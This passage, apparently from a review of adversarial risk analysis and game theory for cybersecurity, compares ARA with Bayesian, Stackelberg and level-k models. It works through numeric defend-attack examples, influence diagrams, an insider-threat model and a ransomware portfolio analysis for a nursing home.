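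where the sum runs over all his options, and λ (lambda) measures how reliably he picks the best one. When λ is 0, he chooses completely at random. As λ grows, he gets closer to always choosing the best option. For the thief who faces a choice between 10 and 7.5, the probability of attacking the database is 0.5 when λ is 0, about 0.56 when λ is 0.1, and about 0.92 when λ is 1. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players are noisy in this way and each responds to the other's noise.

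To use quantal response, the Defender needs the Attacker's payoffs and a value for λ. The resulting probabilities look like an attack forecast, but the Attacker would be unpredictable even if she knew his payoffs exactly, which is not the case in basic ARA. She can combine the two approaches by repeatedly drawing a utility function and a value of λ, then averaging the attack probabilities over the draws. Banks and colleagues also let her put probabilities on different ways the Attacker might decide, such as a one-third chance that he is looking for an equilibrium and a two-thirds chance that he follows a simpler rule.

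*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* also describes a cautious alternative, in which the Defender lists plausible attack probabilities and plans for the worst of them. This needs less precision than a forecast, though she still has to decide which probabilities are plausible.

Rass, König and Schauer (2017), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, address a different problem, where the Defender may not be able to put a number on the damage. They consider attackers who work their way into a network unnoticed over a long period. Experts may disagree about how bad such an attack would be, or may only be willing to call it "moderate" or "severe". Rass and colleagues therefore assign each combination of defence and attack a probability distribution over levels of damage, which can come from expert ratings or simulations. They argue that a Bayesian game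 is harder for practitioners, because someone who struggles to specify one game would have to specify one for each type.

Their method ranks one distribution above another if it makes the worst outcome less likely. Suppose one defence leaves a 1% chance of severe damage and otherwise no damage, while another leaves a 0.9% chance of severe damage and otherwise moderate damage. The method ranks the second higher, although most firms would accept an extra 0.1% chance of severe damage to avoid almost certain moderate damage. This ranking makes sense when the worst outcome would destroy the firm, but seems too cautious otherwise. The Defender doesn't need to know the Attacker's payoffs, because she only tries to protect herself as well as possible.

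### Why the two approaches agree when the Attacker moves second

Banks and colleagues show, with a short argument, that ARA and a Bayesian game give the same advice in the sequential Defend-Attack game.

In the Bayesian game, an Attacker of type τ sees the defence *d* and chooses his best attack, a*(d, τ). If the Defender gives type τ the probability π(τ), her expected utility from *d* is

Σ_τ π(τ) ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ))

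where ψ_D(d, a) is her expected utility when she chooses *d* and he chooses *a*. Now group the types by the attack they would choose. Every type that chooses attack *a* contributes the same ψ_D(d, a), so their probabilities can be added together:

Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) × (total probability of the types that choose *a* against *d*)

In ARA, the Defender draws a utility function and a set of beliefs for the Attacker and finds his best attack. A type is also a utility function and a set of beliefs, so each draw is a type, and the distribution she draws from is the prior. The total in brackets is then the probability that *a* is the best attack in a random draw, which is the attack forecast p_D(a|d). The expression becomes Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d), which the Defender maximises in ARA.

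The example gives the same result. Suppose the firm watches the database on three days in four, and the Attacker knows this. The thief attacks the database, which costs the firm 0.25 × 100 = 25 on average. The vandal gains the same from either system, so he attacks the shop, which is watched less often. This costs the firm 0.75 × 60 = 45 on average. The Bayesian game averages over the types and gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 45 = 31. ARA forecasts a 0.7 chance of an attack on the database and a 0.3 chance of one on the shop, which gives the same expected loss.

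The objection that the prior must be common knowledge has little force here, because the Attacker responds to a defence he can see and only the Defender uses the prior. The two methods can still be expected to agree only if they use the same distribution, they treat ties the same way, and the Defender's choice reveals nothing else that the Attacker cares about. For example, if she privately knows that one system is weak, he might take heavy protection as a sign of weakness, and his response would then depend on that inference.

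For sequential problems, ARA's contribution is mostly practical. It provides a procedure for using what the Defender knows to build the types and prior that a Bayesian game takes as given.

This result also limits what published comparisons show. In Ekin and colleagues' example with ten security protocols, ARA recommended a higher level than the game with a single known Attacker, but a Bayesian game with the distributions they used for ARA would have recommended the same level as ARA. Gil and Parra-Arnau report that ARA generally recommended more caution about deploying automatic detection than standard game theory did, but in their game, too, each side knows the other's payoffs. These comparisons are good evidence that the Defender should represent her uncertainty about the Attacker, but not that ARA is better than a Bayesian game.

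### When neither side sees the other's move

The two approaches can differ when the players move simultaneously, or when each moves without seeing what the other has done. The Attacker then has to guess the Defender's choice, so his best attack depends on his beliefs about her. Write π_A(d) for the probability he gives to her choosing *d*. In ARA, she doesn't know these beliefs either, so she puts a distribution on them as well, written Π_A(d). Each draw now has three parts, and his best attack is the one that maximises

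Σ_d Π_A(d) Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) P_A(s|d, a)

Suppose the Attacker knows nothing about where the firm's team is or how often it moves. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the team watches the database with probability 0.8. The thief then gains 8 on average from attacking either system, so he is willing to choose at random, while the vandal prefers the shop. The thief attacks the database about 54% of the time, which makes the overall probability of an attack on the database 3/8. The firm then loses 37.5 on average wherever it puts the team, so it is also willing to choose at random.

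Suppose that the Defender uses ARA and has no idea what the Attacker expects. She might treat his estimate of the chance that the team is watching the database as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The thief attacks the database if his estimate is below 0.8, and the vandal does so if his estimate is below 0.5. She therefore forecasts an attack on the database with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Watching the database leaves an expected loss of 0.29 × 60 = 17.4, and watching the shop leaves an expected loss of 71, so she should watch the database every day.

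Both calculations use the same types with the same probabilities, and differ only in what the Attacker expects the Defender to do. In equilibrium, his expectation must match her actual strategy, so it is 0.8, whereas in ARA the Defender uses her own estimate of his expectation. She could use 0.8 in ARA too, but the thief would then be indifferent, and her forecast for the database could be anything from 0 to 0.7. In equilibrium, he chooses the database 54% of the time because the Defender must also be indifferent; his maximising expected utility does not determine that number.

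ARA and equilibrium models can give the same answer even when the players move simultaneously. Banks and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction in which one bidder, Daphne, assumes that her rival, Apollo, is looking for an equilibrium, and puts distributions on what each of them thinks the item is worth to the other. Her ARA bid is the same as the Bayes-Nash bid when there are two bidders, but it can differ when there are three, because she may expect the third bidder to bid high while thinking that Apollo expects that bidder to bid low. A common prior rules out that combination of beliefs.

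Dropping the common prior creates more work for the Defender. If she thinks the Attacker is looking for an equilibrium, she needs distributions for his utilities and beliefs, and for what he thinks hers are. If she thinks he is reasoning about her in some other way, she needs a model of that reasoning. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) suggests that ARA solutions are relatively easy to find because ARA solves the problem for only one player, but Banks and colleagues conclude that all of these methods take significant effort.

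### The dispute over rational opponents

In 1982, Harsanyi debated with Kadane and Larkey whether this freedom to choose the Attacker's beliefs is a good thing. He objected that they ignored the players' rationality. Banks and colleagues list the game theorist Roger Myerson as another critic.

The example shows why the objection is serious. Under ARA, the Defender's best choice was to watch the database every day. A rational Attacker who thinks about her problem might work that out and attack the shop. She would then lose 60 instead of the 17.4 she expected. If she anticipates this, she should watch the shop, but then he should attack the database, and so on. An equilibrium ends this regress because it is a pair of strategies that would still make sense if each player knew the other's.

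Kadane and Larkey reply that game theory tends to confuse the normative question of how a rational person should act with the positive question of how people in fact behave. The Defender has to answer the normative question for herself, but she needs to predict what the Attacker will do, and he may not reason as game theorists think he should. Later ARA authors agree. Joshi and colleagues describe ARA as solving the problem for one player, using what that player knows, without trying to find a solution for everyone.

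ARA also uses some of the information that Harsanyi accused his opponents of ignoring. Suppose that, whatever the Defender does, the most the Attacker could gain from attack *a* is less than the least he could gain from attack *b*. Then *a* is never his best choice in any draw, and its forecast probability is 0. Banks and colleagues also show that ARA never recommends a dominated defence (one for which another defence does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one), provided that every attack has a forecast probability above 0. This is because the better defence would have a higher expected utility. In practice, a simulation may estimate a probability of exactly 0 for a rare attack, and two defences that differ only against that attack would then tie.

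Dominance rules out very little, so these results don't settle the dispute. In the example, the best system for the Attacker to target depends on where the team is, so neither attack is dominated, and the Defender can't predict his choice from his rationality alone. To get the equilibrium, she must also assume that his expectations about her are correct.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has correct expectations depends on how he would form them. One way is through experience. In fictitious play, each player counts the other's past moves and responds to the observed frequencies. Banks and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, players who all do this converge to a Nash equilibrium as the number of rounds grows. An equilibrium is therefore a more plausible forecast for a fraud team that has faced the same criminals for years than for a firm facing its first targeted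 attack.

The Defender can also work out whether the objection would change her decision. She should watch the database as long as she thinks the probability of an attack there is above 3/8. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that the Attacker has predicted her choice and will attack the shop, and otherwise keeps her forecast of 0.71. She should still watch the database unless she puts that chance above 47%. This seems a lot to assume for a one-off attack by a stranger, but perhaps not for an experienced group that has been studying the firm.

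The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be fully rational. An ARA analyst can accept this by including an equilibrium-seeking Attacker as one possibility in her forecast.

### When it pays to randomise

In the example, the team moves at random in equilibrium but watches the database every day under ARA. Against a fixed forecast, randomising can never give a higher expected utility than the best single defence. If the Defender chooses each defence *d* with probability q(d), her expected utility is Σ_d q(d) ψ_D(d), which is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the individual defences. With the forecast of 0.71, watching the database on 80% of days would cost the firm 0.8 × 17.4 + 0.2 × 71 = 28.1, compared with 17.4 for watching it every day.

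The same is true if the Attacker sees where the team is each day. He then attacks the other system, so the firm loses 60 when the team watches the database and 100 when it watches the shop. Mixing the two gives an average loss between 60 and 100.

Randomising helps when the Attacker sees the policy but not the day's assignment, because the policy then changes the forecast. To handle this in ARA, the Defender treats each possible set of probabilities *q* as a separate option, forecasts the Attacker's response to it, and computes

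ψ_D(q) = Σ_a p_D(a|q) Σ_d q(d) ψ_D(d, a)

The forecast is now inside the sum and depends on *q*, so this is no longer a simple average. Some policies for the firm's team are:

| Share of days on the database | Thief attacks | Vandal attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Database | Database | 100 |
| 40% | Database | Database | 60 |
| 62.5% | Database | Shop | 37.5 |
| 75% | Database | Shop | 31 |
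| 79% | Database | Shop | 28.9 |
| 85% | Shop | Shop | 51 |
| 100% | Shop | Shop | 60 |

The best policy is to watch the database on just under 80% of days. The firm then loses about 28, less than half of what it would lose by always watching the database. But this policy relies on the thief continuing to prefer the database. If he would gain 35 from it instead of 40, he would switch to the shop once the team watched the database more than 78% of the time, and the firm would lose 47 under a 79% policy. At 75%, the firm loses about 2 or 3 more than under the best policy, but the thief keeps attacking the database as long as he would gain more than 30 from it. A continuous distribution for his gain would include this margin in the calculation.

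The policy of 62.5% costs the firm exactly 37.5 whichever system the Attacker chooses, so it needs no forecast. It is the worst-case solution once the Defender can randomise. The forecast is worth at most about 9 to the firm in this example, so a Defender who has little confidence in it might reasonably prefer the guaranteed cost.

In moving target defence, a firm keeps changing the configuration of its systems to confuse attackers. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) note in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* that researchers often model this as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker sees how often each configuration occurs but not which one is running now.

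Hiding the policy itself can work even better for a while. Brown and colleagues modelled patrols on the border near Yuma, Arizona, where an infiltrator takes the route with the lowest chance of detection. The chance of detecting him was 0.04 with no improvements, 0.11 with visible new checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, and 0.6 with one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks. They add that infiltrators would eventually catch on.

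Adding policies as options makes the computation harder. If there are finitely many possible Attackers, the equivalence result means that ARA solves the same problem as a Bayesian security game in which the Defender commits to a mixed strategy. Conitzer and his colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. For a few systems, the Defender can try a grid of policies, as in the table.

### What reviews of security games have found

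Collins and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to cybersecurity, mostly recent and highly cited work on intrusion detection, moving target defence, information sharing and long-running stealthy attacks. They found that all the approaches gave at least partial guidance, but that most neglected uncertainty about who the attacker is, what he wants and what he can do. As far as they know, hardly any practitioners use these models.

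They recommend that future models represent this uncertainty and use data that firms already have, such as alerts and standard severity scores for software vulnerabilities. ARA represents the uncertainty by design. However, it is not one of the eight kinds of model in their classification, and they did not check any of the models against real-world measurements, so their review can't show whether ARA would do better.

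*A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) covers 127 journal articles from the previous 15 years, on terrorism and other threats as well as cybersecurity. Most assume perfectly rational, risk-neutral players with complete information. The review also found that dropping these assumptions forces researchers to make new ones about how to model the uncertainty, and can make the models too hard to solve. Both problems apply to ARA, which replaces common knowledge with probability distributions that the analyst has to choose.

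More recently, *Research on Joint Game-Theoretic Modeling of Network Attack and Defense* similarly says that many studies are hard to use in practice because they are too simple and assume perfect information.

If a Defender doesn't know how much the Attacker knows, she might assume he knows everything. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested how much this assumption hurts the defence in a simulated network of 50 computers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to train two automated defenders against ransomware attackers that were also learning. One defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender could, and the other against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours. The attacker won if it took over more than 80% of the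 network, and the defender won if it removed the attacker or held out for 500 steps.

Galinkin and colleagues then ran 500 test games in each setting. The defender trained against the all-knowing attacker did worse on average. It used 42% of its actions to restore computers to their original state, the action with the largest penalty, compared with 33% for the other defender, and it did less to make computers harder to attack. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had seen in training.

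This is evidence that pessimism can hurt a defender's performance, but part of the effect may come from the learning algorithm. The pessimistic defender settled on a strategy of limiting its losses and stopped exploring ways to win, and longer training made it worse. An exact worst-case calculation would not have this problem. The experiment also doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, who claimed that a worst-case plan limits the damage, not that it gives the best average result.

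### Matching the model to the situation

The choice depends mostly on what the Attacker can see and how much the Defender knows about him.

| Situation | Suitable model | What the Defender must supply about the Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A single successful attack could ruin her, and she can limit what he is able to do | Worst-case optimisation | The most resources he could have |
| Experts can only rate damage in categories, and she mainly wants to avoid the worst one | A game with distributions as payoffs | His possible attacks, with a range of damage for each |
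| He sees her defence, and she knows his payoffs well | Stackelberg game, by backward induction | His utilities and beliefs |
| He sees her defence, and she is unsure what he wants | ARA or a Bayesian game, which agree | A distribution over his utilities and beliefs |
| He sees how often she uses each defence, but not today's choice | ARA or a Bayesian Stackelberg game, with policies as options | The same distribution, and his response to each policy |
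| He sees nothing, but the two sides have long experience of each other | Bayes-Nash equilibrium | A prior over types that both sides plausibly share |
| He sees nothing, and the encounter is new | ARA | A distribution over his utilities and beliefs, including what he expects her to do |
| She knows his payoffs, but he often makes mistakes | Quantal response | His utilities and a value for λ |

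## Setting out who moves when and who sees what

Analysts who use ARA usually draw an influence diagram to work out what each side can see before they calculate anything. The diagram is a graph with one node for each decision, uncertainty and value in the problem, and arrows joining the nodes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) traces these diagrams to Howard and Matheson, and the versions with several decision-makers to Koller and Milch's work in 2003. A bi-agent influence diagram shows the Defender's problem and the Attacker's problem together.

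### Drawing the diagram

Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertainties and hexagons for utilities. Colours or shading show whether a node belongs to the Defender, the Attacker or both. A solid arrow means that the node at its tail affects the node at its head. A dashed arrow always points to a decision and means that the person deciding already knows the value at its tail.

The one-asset problem has five nodes: her defence, his attack, the outcome, her utility and his utility. Seven arrows join them:

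| Arrow | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence → Attack | Dashed | He sees whether she has defended the asset |
| Defence → Outcome | Solid | Defence cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Attack → Outcome | Solid | There is no breach without an attack |
| Defence → Her utility | Solid | Defence costs her 100 |
| Outcome → Her utility | Solid | A breach costs her 200 |
| Attack → His utility | Solid | An attack costs him 100 |
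| Outcome → His utility | Solid | A breach gains him 200 |

Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption. For example, no arrow runs from the attack to the defence, because the defender has to choose before she knows what the attacker will do. The arrows must not form a loop, and Wang and Neil point out that nobody can solve a diagram unless its decisions have a strict order.

For a real firm, Rajala starts with the asset at risk and then picks the method of attack, since these two choices largely determine what each side stands to gain or lose. Banks and colleagues then build the Attacker's part of the diagram from his goals, capabilities and knowledge. His goals determine his decisions and utility, his capabilities determine which of the Defender's nodes he can affect, and his knowledge determines the dashed arrows. To draw those arrows, the analyst needs a security assessment of what an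 outsider can find out. A criminal can often tell from public records that a website uses a filtering service, but probably not whether the firm has tested its backups.

### Splitting it in two

The analyst next separates the diagram into two ordinary decision problems. In the Defender's problem, the Attacker's utility node disappears and his attack changes from a rectangle to an oval, because she is uncertain what he will do. In the Attacker's problem, the Defender's utility node disappears and her defence becomes an oval.

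The defender first solves the attacker's problem many times to forecast his attack, then puts the forecast into the attack node of her own problem. If an arrow runs from defence to attack, he sees her defence before he acts, so she needs a separate forecast p_D(a|d) for each defence. Without the arrow, she needs only one forecast, p_D(a), but her defence becomes a chance node in his problem, so she also needs a distribution over his beliefs about it.

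Four arrangements cover most problems:

| Template | What he knows when he decides | Controls that fit | His beliefs about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-Attack | Her defence | Traffic filtering, a visible second login step | None needed |
| Simultaneous | Nothing about her choice | Decoy servers, covert monitoring | Whether the control is there |
| Private information | Her defence, but not a fact she knows | Protection for a system whose value or weaknesses only she knows | What her defence reveals about the fact |
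| Defend-Attack-Defend | Her first defence, but not her response | Incident-response plans, restoring from backups, a policy on ransoms | How she will respond |

The name "simultaneous" is slightly misleading because the two sides need not act at the same time. The template still fits if a firm installed a decoy (a fake server meant to attract intruders) years before the attack, as long as the attacker does not know about it.

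A firm's controls often fit different templates. In Rajala's study of a water utility, the Attacker learns the level of traffic filtering by reconnaissance but never learns whether the utility is insured. The diagram therefore needs a dashed arrow from the filtering decision but none from the insurance decision.

### A defence the Attacker cannot see

Removing one arrow from the one-asset problem reverses the advice. Keep his gain from a breach fixed at 200, and suppose he cannot tell whether she has defended the asset. If he thinks she has done so with probability q, an attack is worth this to him:

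(1 − q) × 0.8 × 200 + q × 0.2 × 200 − 100 = 60 − 120q

The Attacker attacks if q is below 0.5. If the Defender has no idea what he believes and treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, she forecasts an attack with probability 0.5 whether or not she defends.

| | He can see the defence | He cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset undefended | −160 | −80 |
| Asset defended | −100 | −120 |

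The defender should buy the defence if the attacker can see it, but leave the asset undefended if he cannot. A hidden defence has no effect on whether he attacks. It only cuts the expected damage from an attack by 120, from 160 to 40, so it is worth its price of 100 only if the chance of an attack is above 100/120, or about 83%.

The defender may also be able to choose whether the attacker sees the defence, for example by announcing it on her website. If she defends and announces it, she loses 100. If she does nothing and stays silent, her expected loss is 160 times the chance that he attacks. She should therefore defend and announce when she thinks that chance is above 62.5%.

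If firms with a certain control normally advertise it, however, an Attacker who finds no mention of it will probably conclude that the Defender lacks it, and his q will be close to 0. A wide distribution for q makes more sense for controls that firms keep quiet about, such as decoys. Announcing a control can also attract attacks. Rajala notes that evidence of strong security may deter an Attacker who wants money but encourage one who wants the prestige of breaking in.

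### What he thinks she thinks

When the Attacker has to guess the Defender's choice, she needs a distribution for his belief q about it. She could get one by imagining how he would analyse her decision problem. But her problem includes forecasting his attack, so he would have to guess her forecast, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end.

Level-k reasoning cuts this off after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent at all. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that the opponent is level 1, and so on. For the hidden defence, start with a level-0 Attacker who attacks half the time:

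| Player | Expects the other side to | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 Defender | Attack half the time | Leave undefended (lose 80, not 120) |
| Level-2 Attacker | Leave the asset undefended | Attack (gain 60, not 0) |
| Level-3 Defender | Attack for certain | Defend (lose 140, not 160) |
| Level-4 Attacker | Defend | Stay away (0, not −60) |
| Level-5 Defender | Stay away | Leave undefended (lose 0, not 100) |

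The level-5 Defender makes the same choice as the level-1 Defender, so the cycle repeats. In the equilibrium, the Defender defends half the time and the Attacker attacks five times in six. Her expected loss is about 133 whether or not she defends.

The Defender has to judge how many levels deep the Attacker is likely to reason. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. It is unclear how well this applies to a criminal group that spends months studying one target. The Defender can also assign probabilities to several levels. If she gives a 50% chance to the level-0 Attacker, 40% to level 2 and 10% to level 4, her forecast is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%. This is below 83%, so she should still not buy a hidden defence.

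Each extra level of reasoning also adds to the defender's work. To derive the attacker's beliefs about her choice by modelling her problem as he sees it, she has to replace her single distribution over those beliefs with three, for what he thinks are her utilities, her beliefs about outcomes and her forecast of his actions.

Rios and Rios Insua advise adding a level only while the Defender has information to put into it. After that, she should directly assess a distribution that sums up whatever else she knows, or use a non-informative one (roughly, one that favours no answer) if she knows nothing more. They also suggest checking whether the resulting advice is sensitive to this last distribution.

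In one example of a hidden defence, the US Department of Homeland Security must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It thinks a hijacking would succeed with probability 0.8 without marshals and 0.1 with them. The Department considers two classes of Attacker and gives the first a probability of 0.8. It thinks an Attacker of the first class can analyse its decision, so it models the decision as he would see it and works out how often marshals would look like the better choice. The result becomes the centre of a fairly wide distribution for his belief that marshals are on board. The Department doesn't know how an Attacker of the second class would reason, so it assesses his belief directly, as leaning towards marshals being on board.

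By their figures, marshals are worth using if the chance of a hijacking attempt is above about 31%. With a threshold like this, the analyst can also stop adding levels when no plausible assumption at the next level would move the forecast across it, because modelling that level cannot change the decision.

Level-k reasoning always puts one player a step ahead of the other. In a mirror equilibrium, by contrast, the Defender assumes that the Attacker is analysing her the same way she is analysing him, and requires the two analyses to be consistent. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which applies ARA to routing convoys past an opponent who can make some roads harder to travel, suggests this approach for cases where the opponent must also learn about the roads as he goes.

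### When the Defender knows something he does not

In the private-information template, the Attacker sees the defence but not some fact *v* that the Defender knows, such as which server holds the customer records. The diagram has a dashed arrow from *v* to her decision and none to his. She makes a separate choice for each value of *v*, while he has to average over the values he considers possible:

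Ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_v P_A(v|d) Σ_s U_A(d, a, s, v) P_A(s|d, a, v)

P_A(v|d) is his belief about the fact once he has seen her defence, because the defence may itself be a clue.

Suppose the asset holds data worth 200 to the attacker, but he knows only that it is worth either 200 or nothing. If he finds it undefended, he may reason that nobody would leave valuable data unprotected. Let r be the probability he still gives to the data being valuable. An attack is worth 0.8 × 200r − 100 to him, so he attacks if r is above 0.625. If the defender treats all values of r as equally likely, she forecasts an attack with probability 0.375 and expects to lose 60 by leaving the asset undefended. Defending it would deter him completely but cost 100.

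In this invented example, lack of protection therefore works as camouflage only if the attacker reads it that way. If the defender thinks r is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, the forecast rises to 0.75 and the expected loss to 120, so she should defend. Her private information helps her only if she also has some idea of how he interprets what he sees.

### A second move for the Defender

Most firms can respond to an attack, for example by isolating infected computers or restoring files, and the Defend-Attack-Defend template includes this response. The defender chooses a first defence d₁. The attacker sees d₁ and chooses an attack *a*. Chance then determines the outcome *s*, and the defender sees *s* and chooses a response d₂.

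She works backwards, so she starts with the response. For each first defence and outcome, she finds the best response:

d₂*(d₁, s) = the d₂ with the highest u_D(d₁, s, d₂)

She then averages over the outcomes, assuming that she will respond in the best way each time:

ψ_D(d₁, a) = Σ_s u_D(d₁, s, d₂*(d₁, s)) p_D(s|d₁, a)

Finally, as in the Defend-Attack model, she averages over the attack forecast and chooses the d₁ with the highest result.

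The forecast comes from his problem, which Joshi and colleagues solve in the same backward order:

Ψ_A(d₁, a) = Σ_s P_A(s|d₁, a) Σ_d₂ U_A(a, s, d₂) P_A(d₂|d₁, a, s)

The last term is what the attacker expects the defender to do after the attack. He has to decide before she responds, whereas she sees the outcome of the attack first. So the regress comes back even though he can see her first defence.

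In the one-asset problem, suppose the defender can respond to a breach by paying 50, perhaps to cancel the stolen passwords, and that this cuts her loss from 200 to 80 and the attacker's gain from 200 to 100. She would always respond, because she would then lose 130 in total instead of 200. If the attacker believes she will respond with probability r, an attack on the undefended asset is worth 0.8 × (200 − 100r) − 100 = 60 − 80r to him, so he attacks if r is below 0.75.

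If she treats all values of r as equally likely, the forecast is 0.75 and her expected loss without the first defence is 0.75 × 0.8 × 130 = 78. This is less than the 100 she would pay for the first defence to deter him, so the response plan changes what she should buy beforehand. If she could convince him that she will respond, he would stay away and she would lose nothing.

*A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* gives an example in which an oil rig's operator chooses whether to insure and, after an attack, whether to stop drilling. The Attacker cannot see either decision, though he may be able to guess the response from company or industry practice. With the paper's figures, attacking is his better choice only when he expects the operator to accept the risk without insurance and to keep drilling. The paper recommends that the operator appear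 to be insured and to care about safety, whatever it really plans.

### Two models of a malicious insider

Joshi and colleagues apply the Defend-Attack-Defend template to an organisation that fears an attack by one of its staff. The organisation can first buy tools that detect unusual behaviour and track where data goes, invest in security measures and staff training, or carry out random audits. The insider sees this choice and launches a small, medium or large attack. The attack succeeds or fails, and the organisation may or may not identify the insider. It then chooses a major upgrade to its defences, a minor one or none.

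With attack probabilities that the organisation simply guessed, training came out best, with an expected utility of −7.6 compared with −9.9 for detection tools. When the organisation instead forecast the attack by modelling the insider's decision, detection tools came out best:

| First defence | Chance of a small attack | Medium | Large | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection tools | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.843 | 8.8 |
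| Security measures and training | 0.499 | 0.189 | 0.312 | −10.65 |
| Random audits | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.699 | −48.22 |

This change comes from the paper's inputs, which are not very plausible. The insider in the model cares most about whether the organisation will upgrade its defences, which it rarely does after a failed attack. Once identified, he can expect a utility of about 82 if his attack failed but about −51 if it was large and succeeded, so he does best by failing. He favours large attacks against detection tools mainly because he thinks they have only a 5% chance of success.

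The organisation's utilities also favour this result. A successful attack does the same harm whatever its size, and the insider cannot choose not to attack, so no defence can deter him. The organisation's best response is a minor upgrade whatever happens, so its second move does not affect its choice of first defence. The example is useful for learning the calculation, but is weak evidence that organisations should buy detection tools.

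The second model adds workplace culture. Staff in a good culture follow procedures and report suspicious behaviour, which can block an attack before it starts. The first defence affects the culture, because employees who feel watched may stop cooperating. Joshi and colleagues put the chance of a good culture at 0.7 with training, 0.5 with detection tools and 0.3 with random audits. Training blocks 80% of attacks in a good culture but only 10% in a poor one. Detection tools depend less on the staff, blocking 90% in a good culture and 70% in a poor one.

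Training is the best choice in this model, with a reported expected utility of 14.36, compared with −7.21 for detection tools and −107.6 for audits. However, the reported values for unblocked attacks do not follow from the paper's other tables. Recalculating from its inputs gives about −1 for training, −8 for detection tools and −46 for audits, so training is still the best choice, but by a much smaller margin.

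The difference matters in the paper's last step, where the organisation is unsure which model is right. It assigns probability 0.3 to the model without culture and 0.7 to the model with culture, then averages the expected utilities. With the published figures, training scores 6.9 and detection tools −2.4. With the recalculated figures, detection tools are narrowly ahead, at −3.1 against −4.1 for training. The organisation should probably treat the two options as about equally good and spend its effort finding out how its staff would react to each.

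An earlier version by Joshi and colleagues divided employees into three groups instead of modelling culture: those who follow the rules, those who do harm without meaning to, and those who plan an attack. Only the last group had a decision node. The other two had chance nodes because they are not trying to outwit the organisation, so it can forecast what they will do from staff surveys or past behaviour. In any diagram, people who do not plan around the defence don't need a decision problem of their own. The later version dropped the groups because the mix of employees an insider meets is different each time.

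### Ransomware at a nursing home

Rajala applies the Defend-Attack-Defend template to a nursing home with sensitive patient records. A criminal may break in, spread through the network, copy and encrypt the files, and demand a ransom. The home first chooses one of 36 portfolios of security measures and insurance. It can turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and keep immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete. It can also buy one of three levels of endpoint detection, software that looks for suspicious activity on its computers, and choose one of two insurance policies or none.

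Each technical control is a gate that the attack has to get past:

| Control | Average chance that the attack gets past | Cost per year | What the Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 97% without, 10% with | €1,500 | Whether it is on, and how well it works |
| Endpoint detection | 80% low, 45% medium, 25% high | €0, €3,000, €8,000 | The level, but he is less sure how well it works |
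| Immutable backups | 90% without, 20% with | €4,000 | Nothing |
| Insurance | Pays 80% or 90% of a ransom | €2,000 or €5,000 | Nothing |

Because the Attacker cannot see the backups, Rajala gives him a belief about them based mainly on a 2025 survey by the security firm Sophos, in which 54% of respondents had used backups to recover their files. Rajala also allows a small chance that the Attacker has found signs of stronger or weaker security, which raise or lower his belief.

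He sets the ransom using the formula

R = w × v / (1 − η)

where *v* is his estimate of what the data is worth to the home, *w* is the share of that value he thinks it would pay, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the chance he gives to its being insured. He never asks for more than *v*. With typical values of €2 million, 0.5 and 0.05, the ransom is about €1.05 million.

He then works back through the gates. These figures use the same typical values, whereas Rajala draws the values at random 20,000 times. If he thinks the backups will fail with probability 0.46, reaching the last gate is worth about €484,000 to him. Low endpoint detection reduces this to about €387,000, and multi-factor authentication reduces it further to about €39,000. After operating costs of €5,000, the attack is worth about €34,000, so he attacks. Without multi-factor authentication, it would be worth about €371,000.

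If the attack gets past every gate, the home makes its second decision:

| Response | Expected cost to the home |
|---|---|
| Pay, with no insurance | €1.05 million |
| Pay, with the cheaper policy | €210,000 |
| Hire a crisis unit (€50,000, with a 25% chance of recovering the data) | €1.55 million |
| Accept the loss | €2 million |

An insured home always pays. An uninsured one usually does, though in some draws another option is cheaper.

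Rajala's best portfolio is multi-factor authentication, immutable backups, the cheaper insurance policy and the low level of endpoint detection, with an expected utility of 0.9969. The runner-up, which has the more expensive policy, scores 0.9962, so the top options are almost equal. The average values above show why this portfolio does well. An attack on it reaches the ransom stage 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6% of the time. If there is one attack a year, each change to the portfolio has this effect:

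| Change | Change in annual price | Change in expected ransom payment |
|---|---|---|
| Drop multi-factor authentication | −€1,500 | +€29,300 |
| Drop insurance | −€2,000 | +€13,500 |
| Drop immutable backups | −€4,000 | +€11,800 |
| Upgrade to medium endpoint detection | +€3,000 | −€1,500 |
| Upgrade to high endpoint detection | +€8,000 | −€2,300 |
| Upgrade to the more expensive policy | +€3,000 | −€1,700 |

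Every change costs more than it saves. Better endpoint detection adds little because multi-factor authentication has already stopped most attacks. When Rajala raised the chance of getting past multi-factor authentication, the best portfolio stayed mostly the same until that chance reached 28%, when a higher level of endpoint detection became worthwhile.

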